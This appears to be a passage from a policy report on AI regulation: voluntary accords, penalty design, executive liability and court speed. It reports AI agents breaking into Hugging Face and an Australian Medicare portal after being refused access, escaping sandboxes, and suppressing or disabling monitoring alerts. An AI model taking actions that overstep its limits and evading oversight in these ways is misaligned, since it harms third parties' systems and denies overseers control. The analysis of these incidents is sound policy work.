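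Existing law may already do some of this. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Clayton told an interviewer that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible", MeriTalk reports. But victims may be unable to prove which model caused their loss, and the largest disasters would bankrupt the company before it had paid.

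Critics of shutdown powers would add checks that apply before any harm occurs. CyberScoop's commentary recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has finished its standards for agents. The audits in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act would fit well with these proposals.

Neither audits nor liability can stop an attack that has already begun, so opponents of shutdown powers have to rely on the developer to switch off its own system. Developers usually have good reason to do so, but OpenAI learned of the July attack only when the victim called. A company that knew of a danger but disputed its seriousness, as Anthropic did in June, might also leave its model running.

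### The White House Accord

The third alternative is a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

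The text calls for four layers of control at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
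3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether the government should later turn its terms into law. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

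Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it because it is not a statute, a valid regulation or a contract. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls and use "will" only for their regular meetings. The accord also includes a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That promise is firmer, but it has no deadline or penalty.

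The accord could still matter in court indirectly. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, a state could sue it for deception under consumer-protection law. Vague promises would be much harder to use in such a case because, as the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted, the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the companies could define safety on their own terms and faced no consequences for a breach, Nautilus reports.

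These criticisms are persuasive, and they weaken the case for relying on voluntary commitments instead of legal powers. A company under commercial pressure could drop its outside auditor and lose only some goodwill. The accord is more useful as a draft for legislation, because six leading companies have now endorsed outside audits and would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them.

Smaller developers may object if the largest companies shape the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at the White House in August, then annoyed smaller laboratories by keeping their rulebook for frontier models private.

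### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel members under government supervision. A similar body for AI would give voluntary standards some of the force the accord lacks.

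Press accounts of the Force's charter and tasks describe several questions for its report to the president:

- Should the law require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards? Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* includes this among the charter's proposals, along with the possible effects of excessive regulation.
- How can federal agencies respond better under the powers they already have, and what role should the federal government play? Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* takes the first question from the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter and the second from Clayton's description of the report.
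- Can existing liability law hold AI companies to account? The law firm Baker Botts mentions this task in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

These accounts do not mention a new shutdown power. The request to strengthen responses under existing powers could lead to more technical staff and faster warnings. It could also lead to more orders like the one in June, as R Street fears.

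The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI enforcement and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group (The National Law Review, 2026, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

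The Force's report is due around 12 February 2027, counting from the charter's adoption. News coverage up to mid-November 2026 shows no sign that the Force has reported.

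## Whether penalties change what developers do

Governments would seldom need to shut down a model if the threat of a fine were enough to make developers meet their safety duties. Supporters of ordinary enforcement think fines can do this if they are large and likely enough. Supporters of a shutdown power suspect that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue will pay the fine and carry on as before. Economists have a theory of how large a penalty should be, and researchers have measured how polluters, employers and websites responded to real penalties.

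### How large a penalty has to be

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, set out the standard theory, which assumes that offenders compare what they gain from breaking a rule with the punishment they can expect. A breach is profitable when G > p × F, where G is the gain, F is the penalty and p is the chance that the offender has to pay it. A company pays only if someone notices the breach, an official decides to act and a court or regulator agrees, so p is often low.

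A developer might be able to release a model a month early by skipping tests that its own safety framework promises. If the early release would bring an extra $100 million in profit, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to make the shortcut unprofitable. A $1 million penalty would leave the shortcut profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught.

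Becker also asked how large a penalty ought to be. If a breach does harm H to other people and is penalized with probability p, a penalty of H/p gives the company an expected cost of H. A breach that does $50 million of harm and is penalized one time in four should therefore carry a penalty of $200 million. A company facing that penalty will break the rule only when it gains more than other people lose.

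Economists often accept a breach as worthwhile when the company gains more than others lose. That is harder to accept for safety duties, because nobody knows how much harm a skipped test will do, and the company would be the one guessing. A legislature that wants every developer to run the tests should set the penalty above G/p, where G is the company's gain from skipping them and p is the probability that it is caught and penalized.

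Dividing by p is also hard to reconcile with proportionality, because a company that gets caught pays partly for violations, its own or others', that went unpunished. If the chance of a penalty is one in a hundred, the formula sets the penalty at a hundred times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times a victim's loss would rarely satisfy due process. That ruling concerns private lawsuits, not civil penalties, but judges might well have similar doubts about a penalty of a hundred times the harm.

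Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. Doubling that chance halves the penalty needed to deter a violation, and audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections all help with detection. An official who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have learned of at most about a third of the losses of control that the company later acknowledged.

Companies may also report themselves if it costs them less. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that deterrence stays the same if the state charges a company that reports itself the average penalty it would expect to pay by staying silent. If the full penalty is $200 million and the chance of being caught is one in four, the company would pay $50 million for reporting itself. The state also learns of the breach without having to look for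 it.

Shavell had earlier pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company cannot lose more than it owns, a limit that no increase in fines can overcome. If a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would therefore refuse to buy a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth ten times its price to society.

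This is a serious problem for critics of shutdown powers who want to rely on liability after a disaster, but much less of one for penalties that apply before a disaster. If the law requires the $1 billion safeguard and the state catches half of the developers that leave it out, a fine of just over $2 billion makes leaving it out unprofitable, and a company of that size can pay. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has the advantage where a company could not pay for the harm it might do. For such a fine to work, however, the law has to name the safeguard, or at least require an adequate one. SB 53 does not require a developer to buy the safeguard unless the developer has promised it in its framework.

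### What the laws and bills allow

The American state penalties are low. California caps them at $1 million per violation and bases the amount on severity, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, and Latham & Watkins reports the same figures for Illinois.

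The federal proposals would fine developers by the day. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that developers could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety or audit requirements. Obernolte kept the daily figure in the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced in the U.S. House the following month.

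| Law or bill | Maximum for breaking a safety duty | Other penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None for the same duties |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, in the version the state Senate passed |
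| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same maximum for withholding information or access, or ignoring a required measure |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $1 million a day | $1 million a day for audit violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $10,000 a day for registration failures; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
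| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day | $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order |

For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, the $3 million penalty for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois equals less than 40 minutes of revenue. The EU's penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

Press reports often give an AI company's revenue as a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A run rate is not audited turnover, and the European Commission's *Article 101* ties the EU's maximum fine to turnover in the preceding financial year. A fast-growing developer with a run rate of $40 billion might have had turnover of only $15 billion the year before. Its maximum fine would then be $450 million.

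Lawmakers deliberately lowered the state penalties. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the new stakes "modest" and said the governor had pressed for the reduction. Even New York's original $30 million maximum was less than seven hours of income for the company in the example.

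A state can collect more if a court counts one failure as many violations, but SB 53's penalty clause does not count each day as a new violation. The federal FRONTIER Act would, so a single breach that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million, or about 0.9% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that put new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Much of the three state frontier laws would presumably become unenforceable, and the daily federal penalties would replace them.

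Both daily penalties for defying an emergency order are weaker deterrents than their size suggests. The company with $40 billion in revenue takes in about $110 million a day. If the order stopped a model that brought in half of that and made $25 million a day after running costs, the company would be $5 million a day better off paying the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty than obeying. The government would therefore need a court to enforce the order. The FRONTIER Act makes that easy, because a judge must order compliance once the government shows that a company has broken an emergency order or is about to. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue.

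The maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a company will actually pay. Under the bill that Lieu and Moran put before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how far the company was to blame, whether it had broken the law before, and whether it disclosed the breach voluntarily. A trivial breach that the company corrects within 30 days would not count as a violation. The EU can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. Such rules let a legislature set a high maximum for the worst cases without threatening a careful company with a ruinous penalty for filing a form late.

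S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would instead set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for anyone who deployed an advanced AI system without complying with its federal evaluation programme. This would rule out a smaller, proportionate penalty for a minor violation. A developer that submitted one document a day late would face the same minimum as one that refused to take part for a day.

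The European Commission can also fine a provider for giving deficient information or refusing access to a model, and the Future of Life Institute explains that the same 3% limit applies. This rule is worth copying because a guilty company would hide evidence if the fine for hiding it were much smaller than the fine for the breach.

American state law is weaker on detection as well as on the size of penalties. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the three frontier laws, so the chance of a penalty depends heavily on the staff and priorities of one office in each state. The industry seems to understand how much detection matters. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared, the trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general. In the objection Mollenkamp quotes, it criticized the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules but did not mention the fines.

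### Fines, inspections and publicity in other industries

Fines have changed conduct in some industries. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water-pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills. They estimated that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills reacted nearly as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because their managers now thought punishment was more likely (a higher p in Becker's terms). Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions.

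States did not choose at random which mills to fine, so something else, such as a tougher governor, may account for part of the fall. Even so, fining one AI developer should also affect the others, because there are few frontier developers and their lawyers will read every enforcement decision. But complying may be harder for them than for mills. Mill managers regularly measure discharges against a numerical limit, so they know what to do once they decide to obey. A developer that sees a rival fined for an insecure sandbox learns that the regulator will enforce its rules, but perhaps not how secure its own sandbox has to be.

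The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace-safety agency chose some sites for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces in high-injury industries with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they report that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. They found no sign that the inspected companies lost sales or were more likely to go out of business.

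Random selection makes this study the most trustworthy of them about cause. It does not isolate the effect of fines, because inspectors also pointed out hazards and ordered repairs. That may not matter much for AI, since the audits in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act would similarly combine advice with the threat of penalties. The larger difference is that AI catastrophes, unlike workplace injuries, are too rare for counting them to be useful, so a regulator would have to count near misses instead, such as agents that get out of a sandbox. OpenAI's 80 or more incidents suggest that there would be enough near misses to count.

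Publicizing penalties can replace some inspections at much lower cost. In 2009, OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares workplaces near employers just above the cut-off with workplaces near employers just below it, since the two groups of employers had behaved much like each other. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

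Publicity would probably have less effect on frontier developers than on a local factory. The factory's neighbours and workers learn something new from a press release about it, while OpenAI was already in the news around the world before California sued it. A finding about which test a company skipped would still help a bank or hospital decide whose model to buy. Publishing the finding is also one of the mildest steps a regulator can take, so it will rarely be disproportionate if the facts are right.

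A small fine can make conduct worse. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late pick-ups at those centres rose to about twice their earlier level, with no such rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine, parents went on coming late. They seem to have started treating late pick-up as a cheap service rather than an imposition on the teacher.

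The result comes from one experiment, which studied parents rather than company boards and used a very small fine. But $1 million is also a very small fine for a frontier developer. An engineer who objects that a shortcut is illegal may have more influence when there is no set fine than when the finance department can budget for one. A state can avoid this by requiring the company to fix the fault as well as pay, so that the fine does not buy permission to continue. It can also raise the penalty steeply for repeated breaches. New York and Illinois triple theirs, though this would have more effect if the first penalty were larger.

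Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and two colleagues pooled the research on deterring corporate crime in *What Works?* (2016). Punishment on its own had no consistent effect across the studies. Regular inspections combined with advice looked more promising, and a mixture of measures worked best. Many of the studies have weak designs and they cover very different offences, so the findings are only a rough guide. They fit Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to combine persuasion with sanctions, and they don't support a law like SB 53, which provides for a civil penalty and little else.

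### Evidence from Europe's privacy fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest parallel to AI enforcement. It has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Regulators have used it against some of the world's richest technology companies.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, with which they might share visitors' data. By the end of 2018 the number had returned to its earlier level. A plausible explanation is that websites feared the maximum penalty at first, then saw that regulators had not imposed any large fines. The AI Act's 3% maximum fine could lose its effect in the same way if the Commission opens no cases in the Act's first years.

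*The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford and colleagues, 2021) found that companies' shares fell by about 1% on average in the three days after a fine was announced. Shareholders' losses were often larger than the fine itself, though the study covered a fairly small number of cases. A developer without listed shares would feel this pressure only when it next raised money.

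Meta's advertising in Europe is better evidence than share prices of whether penalties change a company's conduct. In January 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €390 million for using personal data to target advertisements without a valid legal basis, and gave it three months to comply. Meta switched to a different legal justification and kept the advertisements. In July the EU's highest court cast doubt on that justification too, and Norway's regulator temporarily banned the practice there and threatened a fine of one million kroner a day, roughly $100,000. In August Meta announced that it would ask users for consent, and from November it offered Europeans a choice between accepting targeted advertising and paying a subscription. The European Commission later found that this choice breached another EU law.

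A series of fines, rulings and orders forced Meta to change a profitable practice gradually, but the fines did not persuade it to give the practice up. Each time, it chose the change that cost it least. A frontier developer with good lawyers would probably do the same. It would let auditors in, file its reports and follow its framework, because these steps are easy for a regulator to check and cost far less than 3% of turnover.

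The studies are much weaker evidence about a developer that believes it is in a race for a market worth trillions of dollars, because no paper mill expected to dominate its industry for decades by polluting for another month. If the gain from releasing a model first is that large, G may exceed p × F for any penalty a legislature would pass, and only an order to stop would hold the company back. Larger fines would therefore reduce the need for exceptional powers in most cases, but regulators would still need those powers in the most dangerous ones.

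### Taking away the profit

Instead of imposing a larger fine, the state can order disgorgement, which makes a company hand over the profit from a breach. This is proportionate almost by definition, because the company loses only what it should never have had. But because it loses nothing more, disgorgement deters poorly on its own. A company with a one-in-five chance of losing the profit keeps, on average, four-fifths of it, so the state has to add a penalty.

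Profit is also hard to measure in AI. Many developers spend more than they earn, and a court would struggle to work out how much of a model's income came from releasing it a month early. The Supreme Court held in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) that federal securities regulators seeking a wrongdoer's gains can take no more than the net profits. A developer that loses money would argue that it has nothing to hand over.

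When the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency settles a pollution case, it estimates how much the company saved by delaying or avoiding the required equipment, and adds an amount for the seriousness of the breach. An AI regulator could similarly start from the cost of the tests that the developer skipped. This would usually understate the gain, since the main benefit of skipping tests is a head start on competitors, but engineers and accountants could agree on the figure fairly quickly.

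A harsher penalty is to make the developer delete the model. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos and videos. Deletion suits cases where the company broke the rules in making the model, for instance by using stolen data. Deleting a frontier model could destroy billions of dollars of work and take a tool away from millions of people who did nothing wrong. Ordering deletion over a late report or a gap in a framework would fail every step of the proportionality test except perhaps the first. Deletion is also permanent, so a court should be more reluctant to order it than to suspend a model.

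### Holding executives personally liable

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who ordered the shortcut may already have collected a bonus and left. Personal liability penalizes the person who made the decision. It also partly avoids Shavell's problem, because the threat of prison or an industry ban works even when the company could never pay for the harm.

Massey Energy, an American coal company, illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty of prosecuting executives. Its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia had received hundreds of safety citations before an explosion killed 29 miners there in 2010, so penalties had evidently not been enough. In 2015 a jury convicted the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine-safety standards. He served a year in prison and paid a $250,000 fine. But the jury acquitted him of the more serious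 charges, and the conviction came more than five years after the explosion. Prosecutors had to prove what he knew and intended, which could be harder in AI, where safety rules are far less settled than in mining.

If liability depends on knowledge, executives have a reason to avoid learning about problems. American food law deals with this by holding senior officers responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. His fine was $250. A modest personal fine of this kind might make an AI executive ask more questions about sandbox security. Prison without proof of fault would be disproportionate, particularly while experts disagree about how to contain the most capable agents.

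Certification is a better model for AI. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their financial reports. Those who certify a report they know does not comply face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully. A similar rule could require an AI executive to certify each year that the company follows its own safety framework. An executive who later claimed ignorance would have to admit to signing the certification without reading it. The FRONTIER Act requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report but does not require the developer's chief executive to certify compliance.

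The evidence that personal liability deters violations is weaker than the evidence on inspections, because no government has randomly assigned such liability to executives. Personal liability could also backfire if good safety staff refuse jobs that carry a risk of prosecution, or if companies appoint junior managers to take the blame. Florida has named Sam Altman personally in its civil suit against OpenAI. Whether he is held liable for the company's conduct should depend on what he decided or could have prevented, not on his fame.

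### Criminal penalties

Criminal penalties add stigma and the possibility of prison, but prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That standard suits cases of lying or defiance better than cases of bad test design. Federal law already punishes knowingly false statements to federal officials with up to five years in prison, so a developer that falsified a report to a federal safety agency could face prosecution without any new AI-specific crime.

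Convicting a company can do damage out of proportion to the offence. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm could no longer audit listed companies, and tens of thousands of employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost ceased to operate. Prosecutors would face the same danger with a frontier developer whose models run inside hospitals and banks. They could reduce it by charging the individuals responsible, or by suspending the company's prosecution while it carries out agreed reforms.

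The FRONTIER Act reserves its criminal penalty for people who wilfully break an emergency order or direct others to do so. They could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. This limit is sensible in one respect, because an order gives executives exact notice of what the company must stop doing, which a general duty to be safe does not.

The same clause covers provisional orders, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue for up to 45 days before making a full finding of danger. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. An executive who believed the Secretary had misread the evidence could get a hearing only inside the department, and would meanwhile have to obey or risk prison. Congress could limit the criminal penalty to final orders and enforce provisional ones with a much higher daily fine, which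 the government would refund if a court later found the order unlawful.

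## Whether ordinary procedure is fast enough

A fine can't stop a model that is doing harm now, though it may change what the company does next time. Supporters of a shutdown power say courts and regulators are also too slow to stop such a model. Four recent cases allow a rough test of that claim. The table shows days from the end of each incident, except for Fable 5, where it shows days from the model's release because the trigger was a weakness rather than an attack.

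### Where the time went

| Case | Starting point | Detection | Authorities learn of it | First step by the enforcer | Binding order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | 13 July 2026 | OpenAI traces it to its agents on day 7 | Day 8, from OpenAI's public statement | California investigates in September; subpoena on day 79 | None by mid-November; suit on day 126 |
| Medicare portal in Australia | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI has a record of it by day 54 | Day 83 | The agency closes its portal on day 88 | None |
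| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Shooting of 17 April 2025 | No single date | No single date | Criminal inquiry; civil suit on day 410 | None by mid-November; motion on day 529 |
| Weakness in Fable 5 | Release on 9 June 2026 | Amazon researchers, by day 3 | By day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |

The Commerce Department was by far the fastest. It didn't have to prove anything to a judge before issuing its order, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. Lifting the order took another 18 days.

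None of the 126 days before California sued OpenAI were spent in court. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so late disclosure accounts for only eight of those days. Attorney General Rob Bonta served his subpoena 71 days after the announcement and sued 47 days after that. OpenAI may be partly responsible for the last 47 days, if it gave the state as little information as the complaint alleges.

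Bonta could have asked a judge for a temporary order in late July, but he would have had little evidence beyond what the two companies had published, and the attack was already over. Press reports on the November suit don't mention a request for a temporary order either, so the state apparently thinks it can wait for a trial or doesn't yet have the evidence for anything faster.

Florida did ask for one, but Attorney General James Uthmeier filed his motion 119 days after suing. Some of his grounds were new. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and the Australian incident, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Still, judges tend to doubt that a matter is urgent when the plaintiff has waited months to say so. The court has been slow too. By mid-November, it had had the 49-page motion for about seven weeks, with no reported ruling.

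### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, nearly all the delay came before any official knew there was a problem. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get statistics from a portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

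OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

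- By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had documented it.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI reported it by email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office heard about it.

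The email came 83 days after the break-in, and the portal closed 88 days after it. The first interval is sometimes given as 84 days, but that count uses the Californian date for the break-in (18 June) and the Australian date for the email. A shutdown power would not have shortened the 83 days, because no official had anything to act on. It would not have helped much afterwards either, because the agent had long since finished its work and Services Australia needed to close the hole in its own server.

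A reporting deadline would have helped more. If a rule like New York's had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have known 26 days sooner. Under the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have known two weeks sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

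Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting them to the government is currently voluntary. It also says that Australia will make reporting compulsory in a bill planned for next year. The more cautious official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

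No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the Medicare break-in. It found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search through billions of old training and evaluation runs. Detection could also get harder. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint.

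### How quickly a judge can act

American courts can issue two kinds of order before a trial. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a few days. A preliminary injunction usually lasts until the case is decided, and the judge has to hear both sides first.

In federal court, a judge may grant a restraining order without hearing the defendant. The plaintiff must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury would happen before the defendant could be heard, and its lawyer must explain any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period. The defendant can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. California's state courts have similar rules. A lawyer normally has to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, and a judge who grants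 a restraining order generally has to schedule the next hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

Judges have already used these orders against dangerous software. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to act against Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The judge agreed the same day, without warning the operators, and the order cut off 277 internet domains. In April 2011 a judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers behind Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords, and send infected computers a command to stop running it. The government thus got something close to a stop order through ordinary procedure. But these were easy cases, because the plaintiffs had prepared in advance and the operators were criminals who were unlikely to appear in court. An AI developer would have good lawyers and a lawful business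 to defend.

The standard for a preliminary injunction in federal court comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar that can harm whales. The plaintiff has to show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours it;
4. the order is in the public interest.

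The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, mainly because it gave great weight to realistic training. It also said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify a preliminary injunction.

The requirement that harm be likely may matter more for AI than speed does. If a developer's agents have broken into three companies in a month and the developer plans to resume the same tests on Monday, a plaintiff can probably show that more harm is likely. But if experts put the chance that a new model will help someone start an epidemic at 2%, the harm isn't likely in the ordinary sense, even though the expected loss could be enormous. A judge who applied the test strictly would refuse the order, however quick the hearing.

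### When the government is the plaintiff

The test is easier for some public enforcers. Congress has told courts to weigh the equities and the chance of success when the Federal Trade Commission seeks a preliminary injunction, so the Commission doesn't have to prove irreparable harm separately. Other federal agencies can't assume the same treatment. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal labour board must meet the full *Winter* test because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. A future AI statute should therefore say which test applies.

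*Winter* doesn't govern state courts, where California and Florida are suing OpenAI. California's rule, from the hazardous waste case *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), favors the state. If a public body is enforcing a law that specifically allows injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that an injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harm on each side.

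California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, so Bonta could rely on that presumption. A narrow request would be more likely to succeed, because OpenAI could plausibly claim grave harm from a halt to all training, but hardly from an order to disconnect one testing environment from the internet.

Judges don't grant urgent orders just because an election or a product launch is close. In October the Florida Republican Party asked a court in Highlands County, where Uthmeier filed his motion, to block a political advertisement about him without first hearing from the defendants. The judge told the party to serve them and arrange a hearing, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026). This is weak evidence about AI cases, because American courts are especially reluctant to stop political speech in advance, but it shows that a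 judge can respond quickly to an urgent request without granting it.

### Reply periods in the EU

The EU must give developers at least 21 days to reply before a fine, and normally at least ten working days before most other measures. These periods are short compared with the time the Commission will need to prepare its findings. According to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the draft rules gave the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine.

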